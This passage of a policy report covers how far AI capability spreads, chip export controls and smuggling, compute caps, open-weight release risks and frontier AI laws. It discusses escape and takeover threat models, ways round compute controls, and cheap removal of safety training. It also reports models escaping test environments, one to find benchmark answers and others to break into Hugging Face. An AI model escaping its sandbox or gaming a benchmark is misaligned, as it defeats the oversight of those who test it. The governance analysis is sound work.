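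Bernardi and colleagues consider a slower loss of control, in which companies, ministries and armies hand over decisions because AI seems more efficient. Governments could restrict automation where the stakes are high, require people to approve important decisions, and remove AI systems that decide badly. These measures would work only while people were still able to judge the decisions and remove the systems.

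Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough here. She writes that people have long experience with criminals using new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. There may also be no adaptation buffer. It helps against a gang because defenders have had the stronger model for months. If the strongest model is itself the attacker, the danger begins when the capability first appears, and the defenders' best tools may be weaker models or copies of the one that escaped. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open models and more competition, which they favour for other reasons, might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

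Critics told Buterin that superintelligence might arrive within six years, too soon for his defences to be ready. In 2025 he proposed two ways to gain time. The first was to make the owners of computers and laboratories liable if an AI hijacked their equipment to cause a catastrophe, giving them a strong reason to secure it. If that was not enough, industrial AI hardware could carry a chip that shut it down unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The aim would be to cut the world's compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

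He called both measures stopgaps because he expected a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Each of the three bodies would also have a veto over every large AI data centre, which is a narrow form of the central power he distrusts. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he had come to regard attempts to slow AI as hopeless. If AI cannot be slowed, the defences would have to be ready before the first system able to escape, and nobody knows when that will be.

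## How many actors can build dangerous AI, and whether control of chips keeps the number small

If only six companies can build a dangerous system, their host states can watch them all, but if six thousand groups can, states would need something much closer to the preventive policing that Bostrom describes, because the yearly risk rises steeply with the number of capable actors. The four answers therefore disagree first about facts, namely how many capable actors there are and whether anything can keep that number small.

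The number of actors depends on what "build" means. A lab can train a frontier model from scratch. A developer with less money can match the frontier models of a year or two ago. Someone with moderate skills can adapt an open-weight model, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Many more people can run an open-weight model. The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the last column is a judgement because nobody counts these actors.

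| Threshold | Cost | Hardware | Actors in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | About a billion dollars or more | Around 100,000 AI chips | Four to ten companies |
| Match an older frontier model | Millions to hundreds of millions, depending on its age | Thousands of chips | A few dozen organisations |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | One chip to a few servers | Tens of thousands of people |
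| Run an open-weight model | A gaming computer, or tens of dollars an hour for a rented server | One graphics card to one server | Millions of people |

The leading labs do not publish the cost of a training run, but their spending gives a rough guide. *Our latest work*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. If a tenth of that quarter's spending went on one model's final training run, the run cost about a billion dollars, which few companies can pay. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models. In a September 2026 ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

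Matching an older model costs far less than building a leading one. DeepSeek estimated the rental cost of the 2,048 Nvidia chips used in its V3 model's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, rates V3, released in December 2024, level with a Claude model released 9.8 months earlier.

Adapting an existing model costs even less. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, using one chip and less than 200 dollars. The largest open models now have more than a trillion parameters, so removing their safety training needs more hardware, though probably thousands of dollars' worth rather than millions. Just running a model of that size takes a server with about eight data-centre chips. Smaller models fit on a gaming card, and Epoch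 AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that the best of these match frontier performance within a year.

Only training uses enough chips for a government to notice easily. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone who can rent a server gains a capability that only a handful of companies had before, however much the model cost to train.

### How far open models lag

The time between a closed model and an open equivalent is therefore a better guide to the spread of a capability than the price of training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index that combines many tests on one scale. It counts the days from the public release of the first closed model to score as well as the open model until the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November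 2026. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag of open models behind closed ones grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model, so a measurement from a single date can mislead. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026 on its own index, which it compares to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These measures count from a closed model's release, but the lab may have had the capability in private for some time before.

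Particular skills matter more than general scores for the dangers at issue here. In cybersecurity, Barry's October 2026 estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is based on comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The evidence on biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on both biological and cyber tasks.

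The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make open models look better than they are. Even ten months is short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

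### From a billion dollars to a million

Costs are falling quickly, but the best-known figure measures the cost of using AI rather than building it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the price falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a hard science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) put the rate at five- to tenfold a year.

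A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so some of the fall in price may be subsidy. In any case, the cost of training a model is different from the price of using one. A group that trains its own model needs compute for the whole run before the model can answer anything, and companies often cut the cost of use by offering a smaller model that a much bigger one helped to train.

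For training, the usual estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Chips also deliver roughly a third more computing per dollar each year. Together these cut the cost of training a model of fixed ability about 3.8-fold a year. If the cost falls by a factor r each year, a billion-dollar run becomes a million-dollar run after

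t = ln(1,000) / ln(r) years.

With r = 3.8, the cost falls a thousandfold in 5.2 years, so a model that cost a billion dollars in late 2026 would cost a million in early 2032. At Roodman and Bye's rate of 13, which does not apply to training, the same fall would take 2.7 years. Ho and colleagues' data are compatible with halving times from five to 14 months, which would give between three and a half and eight years.

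The estimate could easily be too slow, because it uses no models from after 2023 and leaves out the savings from training a new model on a stronger model's answers. It could also be too fast for a newcomer, who has to learn through failed experiments what an established lab already knows. Either way, a few years pass between when only a handful of companies can train such a model and when a small firm or a rich cult can. Controls on compute are meant to lengthen that period and make use of it.

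### Following the chips

Advanced chips are convenient to control because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's leading AI chips, for designers such as Nvidia and Google. A government that wants to know where the chips are can start by tracking them from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

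The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022. Its rules presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, for example by showing that the government has approved the chip's designer. Exporters need a licence to send restricted chips to certain countries.

The terms of those licences changed twice in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing sales to China with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. Under the Federal Register notice, exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply and that the buyer has adequate security, and an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States. The law firm Pillsbury adds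 that shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of those to American customers, and that buyers must screen remote users.

In November the same office tightened the rules, because a Chinese company could avoid the export ban by renting chips that stayed in another country. The new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is American-owned. The rule formally abolished most of a worldwide licensing system dating from January 2025, including an export category for model weights that the US government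 had already said it would not enforce.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points on an official scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Large training runs typically achieve around 40 per cent of a chip's peak speed. At that rate, 760 H100s would exceed the 2025 treaty draft's limit of 10^24 operations in less than six weeks. The rule adds up data centres only if they are linked, so a customer might also stay under the threshold by renting a little from each of several separate ones. The rule could slow a race between large labs, but it was not designed to keep a determined small group from training a model.

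The customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud providers could catch some of these groups. Reporting thresholds instead require developers to disclose large training runs themselves. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 executive order set the American threshold at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

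A licence does little if the chips move after delivery, so several proposals would verify each chip's location. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that responds to signals from servers at known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip supposedly in Kuala Lumpur responds to a server in Singapore within a round trip of five milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres from Singapore and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the response but can't speed it up. However, each chip signs its responses with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could use a computer in Malaysia to respond for a chip in Shenzhen.

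### Smuggled chips

Chinese customs recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap of about 3.2 billion as a sign of smuggling. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country, and trade statistics do not show which chips a server contains. If smuggling explains the whole gap, and each chip with its share of the server cost 40,000 dollars, about 80,000 chips reached China. If they were H100s working together, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

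*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four American federal cases since 2025 in which people used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers found traces of a newer restricted chip in Chinese models. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (WireScreen) identifies several Chinese firms that claim to resell restricted chips to Russia.

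Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began to require permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025, and it has enforced the requirement. In June 2026 its customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about 13 million US dollars), that had been declared as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another interception in October. Supporters of interstate order hope for this sort of policing on other states' behalf. The two shipments together come to less than 1 per cent of the earlier gap in the trade figures, although nobody knows how much smugglers have sent since.

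The controls still appear to have limited China's total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the frontier, so limiting a capable lab's chips has evidently not kept it far behind. Limits may do more against a group that has neither the expertise of Moonshot or DeepSeek nor a government willing to overlook its chip imports. But they cannot stop a group that only wants to adapt an open model, because the few servers needed would fit on one smuggled pallet.

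### How inspectors would check a cap

A treaty cap needs proof that no large training run has taken place anywhere. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could get it. Each country would declare its AI chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to check that none left. They would exclude sites too small to matter. At the rest, operators would log what every chip did, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trusted, to see whether it gave the same results. Finally, the operator would have to show that the unexplained chip hours were too few for a forbidden run.

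That last step is hard if the cap is low. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed needs about 700,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so its operator could hide a forbidden run in less than a thousandth of them. With a cap of 10^26 operations, the operator would have to hide about 8 per cent of the year's chip-hours.

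Inspectors could make the work easier by limiting the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train a large model, they constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could serve customers but would be inefficient at training together, and inspectors would not have to read the lab's code. Another idea is to put a tamper-proof processor beside each chip to record what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the methods they describe would need years of development, but they argue that more intrusive inspections could often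 substitute for these methods in the meantime.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

A cap on training operations limits what developers can build only while the compute needed for a given ability stays the same. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today and that requirement halves every eight months, a developer could train an equally capable model under a cap of 10^24 operations after about four and a half years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts regularly lower the threshold, using tests of what models can do with less compute. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a new law.

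But a lower threshold brings more people under inspection. Performing 10^24 operations in 90 days takes about 325 H100s, while 10^23 takes 33, which fit in five ordinary servers. At that level inspectors would have to visit universities, hospitals and banks, and a policy for watching ten companies would become one for watching many thousands of chip owners. This is Toner's point about a bomb that needs less uranium every year. Inspecting so many owners would bring compute control close to the surveillance its supporters hope to avoid.

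Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion parameters on computers across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, a small fraction of the treaty draft's cap, and was less efficient than using one data centre. A state or firm hiding from inspectors might accept that. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites.

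Export controls apply mainly to new sales, and the world already has many chips. Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A cluster with a thousandth of that capacity could pass 10^24 operations in about 15 days. Old chips wear out and use more electricity for the same work, so a strict registry of new chips would gradually cover most of the supply. But it would miss most of the chips that matter in its first few years, which on current trends may be the important ones.

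The fourth weakness is that a model can make up for less training by working longer on each problem. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps often lead to better answers. A cap on training does not cover this extra computation. Someone with a moderately capable model could rent enough compute to have it attempt one difficult task thousands of times. Customer checks would reveal a large rental, but prices are falling. At a 13-fold drop each year, a task that needs $1 million of run-time compute today would need about $77,000 next year and about $6,000 the year after.

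### Signs that the number is out of control

The lag between closed and open models could shrink just because Moonshot and a few other well-funded labs had improved, without more actors becoming able to build dangerous AI. The governments of the countries where these labs work know where to find them. Better measures of the spread are the smallest amount of compute anyone has used to train a model that passes a fixed test of dangerous ability, and the number of independent developers who have trained such a model. The test might measure whether a model can guide people without training in biology through the hardest steps of making a pathogen.

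If a little-known group passed such a test with a model trained on a few hundred chips, chip controls would no longer be keeping the number of actors able to build dangerous AI small. The group could have bought the chips second-hand, rented them below the American threshold or spread them over several buildings, all without a licence officer or inspector noticing. If developers continue to pass only with tens of thousands of chips, there will still be few enough of them for states to deal with one by one. Nobody publishes a regular count of this kind, but governments that test models could start one.

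In cybersecurity, the release of GLM-5.3 is already a sign that chip controls can't restrict adapting and running dangerous models to a few actors. The controls can still limit how many copies of a model an attacker runs at once, which matters for an attack on thousands of targets but much less for an attack on one hospital. If no open model has a dangerous ability yet, only labs near the frontier can release one that does. There are perhaps a dozen or two of these labs, most of them in the United States and China, and chip controls can currently do no more than keep the number that low.

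## What can still be done once a model's weights are public

Chip controls mainly restrict training and do little about a model that a developer has already published. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. If each parameter takes up half a byte, the model is about 1.4 terabytes. Anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing, since the model fits on an ordinary hard disk and can be copied over a gigabit connection in a little over three hours.

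Once a model's weights are public, its developer also can no longer monitor how people use it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed because the group was using Claude through the company's servers, and it closed the group's accounts. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, the model's developer could not have seen what the group was doing or cut off its access.

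Later improvements do not reach existing copies either. People install a browser's security fixes to protect themselves, but someone who wants a model for an attack will keep the old version. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. Whatever Moonshot changed in the next version did not alter existing copies of K3. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, warns that the cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

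The danger from a model can still fade. Defenders can fix the software flaws it can find, so an old model may become a poor hacking tool. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen does not go out of date in the same way.

### Why export law leaves published models alone

States usually keep dangerous technology from foreigners through export controls, which they designed for things that a seller sends to a buyer. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which include the United States and Russia but not China, agree on a common list of sensitive goods, and each controls exports under its own laws. The general notes in its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempt technology and software "in the public domain", meaning available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright restrictions don't remove the exemption, so a model released under a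 licence can still be exempt. The European Union copies the list into its own law, and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records no change to the general notes.

American law has a similar exemption. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the federal export regulations, unclassified software that anyone can download from a public website is outside the rules. The exemption does not cover some encryption software or files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun files are the closest precedent for model weights, because both are dangerous for what they do when someone loads them into a machine. Governments can therefore decide to control a published file, although gun files still circulate online.

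The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the exemption when it freed more encryption software in 2011. In the passage reprinted by Visual Compliance (2011), a trade-compliance firm, the bureau notes that no rule stopped people from making such software public and that anyone could then download it, so removing the controls would change nothing. This argument is convincing for copies that already exist, but it does not settle whether a government should restrict publication.

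The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* created an export category for model weights in January 2025. It also warned cloud providers to ask whether foreign customers training such models meant to take them abroad. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the category had a threshold of 10^26 training operations but excluded open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones. Each advance in open models would therefore have freed some closed models from control. With open models about three months behind closed ones, a new closed model's weights would have stayed under control for only about three months.

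The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that it was still legally in effect a year later (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed it only in November 2026, through its rule on rented chips (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

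American export law therefore no longer has a category for model weights, open or closed. The government can still act against particular closed models. In June 2026 it abruptly issued an export control order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The article also reports that a voluntary White House scheme for testing models' cyber abilities before release does not cover open-weight models. It suggests that officials may have left them out because users can remove the safeguards, and because Washington wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Removable safeguards are a poor reason to skip a review, because testers can measure what a model can do without safeguards, and the last chance to act on the results is before release.

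### Whether publishing weights is free speech

An American law against publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s, American encryption controls required people to get a licence before putting strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. It held that his source code was speech, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, without firm deadlines or proper court review. The judges stressed that they were not calling all software expressive. The ruling is not a binding precedent, because the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, as the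 government loosened its rules in 2000.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 2000 another appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules. The judges said the government could still regulate code for what it does, if the rules served a substantial interest and restricted speech no more than necessary. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it.

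Bernstein and Junger had written code that other people could read and learn from. Weights are numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and nobody can read an idea in them directly, so a court might give them less protection. Or it might treat them like source code because researchers study and discuss both in much the same way. Even if weights are speech, the Junger ruling leaves room for a narrow law about dangerous abilities. A law that let officials refuse permission for any large model, with no deadline or clear standard, would look much like the rules that Bernstein challenged.

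These cases concern only American law. Most of the best open models come from China, whose government could stop a release with little risk that its courts would intervene.

### Duties before release

Since a developer can change so little after release, most proposals put the main duties before it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers assess both the model they plan to publish and the full range of altered versions others might make. Auditors would need full access to the weights and would test how dangerous the model could become if someone tried to misuse it.

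OpenAI tested for tampering in this way before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, which supports the view that this release added little danger. But a rule based only on what each release adds can miss a steady rise. Ten releases that each add three points raise the total by thirty, even if none seems important by itself.

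Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing 100 billion dollars of harm if its developer publishes it, an expected harm of 1 billion dollars. Testing it for three more months before publication would cost the public 300 million dollars in lost benefits. If the tests have a chance c of revealing the danger in time, waiting prevents c × 1 billion dollars of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when c is above 0.3. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, waiting prevents almost no harm, which is how the unilateralist's curse weakens careful developers' reasons for restraint.

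Some developers delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from part of its paperwork, but still requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful ones.

In 2024, NTIA, the agency that advises the American president on telecommunications, recommended that the government collect evidence about open models and compare it with set thresholds before changing policy. Such monitoring can improve decisions about the next model, but by the time the evidence about a published model crosses a threshold, people in many countries will have copies.

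### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Most safeguards teach a trained model to refuse certain requests but leave the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that existing safeguards usually fail when users modify the model. Developers are working on training methods that make models resistant to tampering, and on "unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes both as promising but at an early stage.

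Filtering removes hazardous material from the training data before the model can learn from it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch without text that might help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. They were the most resistant in all but one of the comparisons, and they did no worse at unrelated tasks. Harmless further training of the kind ordinary users do weakened some other safeguards but not the filtering.

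The tested attacks used little compute, however. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly nine hours on one H100 chip. Finding that much relevant text may be harder than paying for the chip, but the tests are weak evidence of how filtering would hold up against an attacker with a large budget. Filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with the question. They would help a novice less than an unfiltered model would, but might still help someone who already has the right documents.

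Moonshot used filtering on one of the strongest open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that when the company introduced the model in October 2026, it announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, Constantin reports, a version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. A rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent, so an attacker could regain half of the missing ability by switching models.

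Filtering may work better for biology than for hacking. A model can do most ordinary work without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing it. K3.1 Pro nearly matches the best closed models at coding, and its developer could hardly remove that skill without ruining the product. Moonshot's scores also measure the model as released, not how much work it would take to restore what the company removed.

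### Hosts, cloud providers and courts

Most people get open models from a few websites, the largest being Hugging Face. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board, but copies remained available elsewhere. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent of them delete it on request, ten copies are left, and any of their owners can post it again. Removal still makes a model harder to find, which may stop casual misuse. Hosting sites can also be hacked. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

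Cloud providers have more control for now, because the largest open models do not fit on a home computer. A company that sells answers from a hosted model can see every request and, much like a closed lab, refuse dangerous ones or close an account, though a company that only rents out servers sees much less. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot's licence for K3 puts commercial obligations on companies that earn enough from selling access to it. Developers could use such licences to require safety filters, and governments could require the filters by law. Cloud providers' control weakens as the models that fit on a gaming computer improve.

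Liability could make developers more careful before release if victims could win their lawsuits. A hospital suing over a cyberattack would have to show which model the attackers used, that the attack would have failed without it, and that the developer should have expected such misuse. The attackers may have altered the model or used several, making it harder to identify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) includes provenance and forensics among the safeguards for open models. Better methods in these areas could help investigators trace an altered copy to its source. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hospital that won might still be unable to collect damages from a developer abroad.

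### Stolen weights

Someone can steal a model and publish it against its developer's wishes. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum. Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies, but the model kept spreading.

A stolen closed model could be more dangerous than anything its developer would have chosen to release. Closed labs rely partly on filters that run on their own servers, and a thief would get the weights without the filters. A government that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so one more actor would have the capability, but a thief who posted them would give it to everyone with a suitable server.

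Good security does not prevent every kind of copying. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. That would have transferred some of Fable's ability to K3 without access to Fable's weights.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The case for publishing filtered models would be much stronger if a large one still lacked the filtered ability after release. Governments could test this by giving each of several expert teams a filtered model, a million dollars and six months to restore the ability. The filtering would be good enough if restoring the ability cost at least as much as the cheapest other way of getting it, because an attacker would then gain nothing by starting from the filtered model. By this standard, K3.1 Pro's filtering achieves little while V4.1-Flash is freely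 available, but similar filtering by every developer of open models could achieve more.

A serious harm would be evidence for restricting open models if it were traced to one of them, a closed lab would have refused the request or caught the attacker, and no other open model would have worked. Investigators would probably need the attacker's computer to establish this. Because nobody monitors private use, such a case could go unrecognised, so the lack of a proven one is only weak evidence that open models are safe.

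Tests of ability are somewhat reassuring for now, but that may not last. In July 2026 American and British government testers tried K3 on 41 hacking tasks. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. NIST, the American standards agency, says its overall estimate of K3's cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it rests on this one benchmark. About three months later, K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test, even with the cuts.

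## Whether the states that host the labs will restrain them

Host states can easily find their frontier labs. They can inspect a lab, fine it, order it to stop or prosecute its managers, so whether they restrain the labs depends mainly on whether they want to. The United States and China matter most because they host most frontier labs.

### The laws so far

The European Union, California, New York and China have adopted rules that cover frontier models. The table compares these rules as of early December 2026.

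| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10^25 training operations | Test models, reduce severe risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Formal requests for information since August 2026 |
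| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
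| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Services offered to the Chinese public, whatever their compute | Pass a security assessment and register before launch, if the service could sway public opinion | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | Campaigns against thousands of products |

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that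 he found the office very cooperative before that date. He reports that developers of the riskiest models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties.

Few frontier labs are based in the EU, however, and Mistral is the best known of them. The Commission can threaten American and Chinese labs mainly with the loss of their European customers.

Most of the leading American labs are based in California. A state law in force since January 2026 makes their voluntary safety frameworks enforceable by the state's attorney general. A large developer must report a critical incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the law sets no limit on risk, so a lab that publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards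 that its own framework required, but OpenAI denied the accusation.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A lab with a yearly revenue of 50 billion dollars takes in a million dollars about every ten minutes. The European maximum is more significant, at eleven days' revenue.

China's regulators can block a service before launch, which California's cannot. But most of the 31 risks in the technical standard for their security assessment concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. The measures exclude research and any product that the Chinese public cannot use. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China took action against more than 3,500 products. The agency can clearly reach companies, but it has not yet shown that it would stop a lab because a model might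 help someone make a pathogen. A government-backed framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is not binding.

### Two bills for Congress

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 with bipartisan support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

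Congress has made slow progress on AI legislation. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

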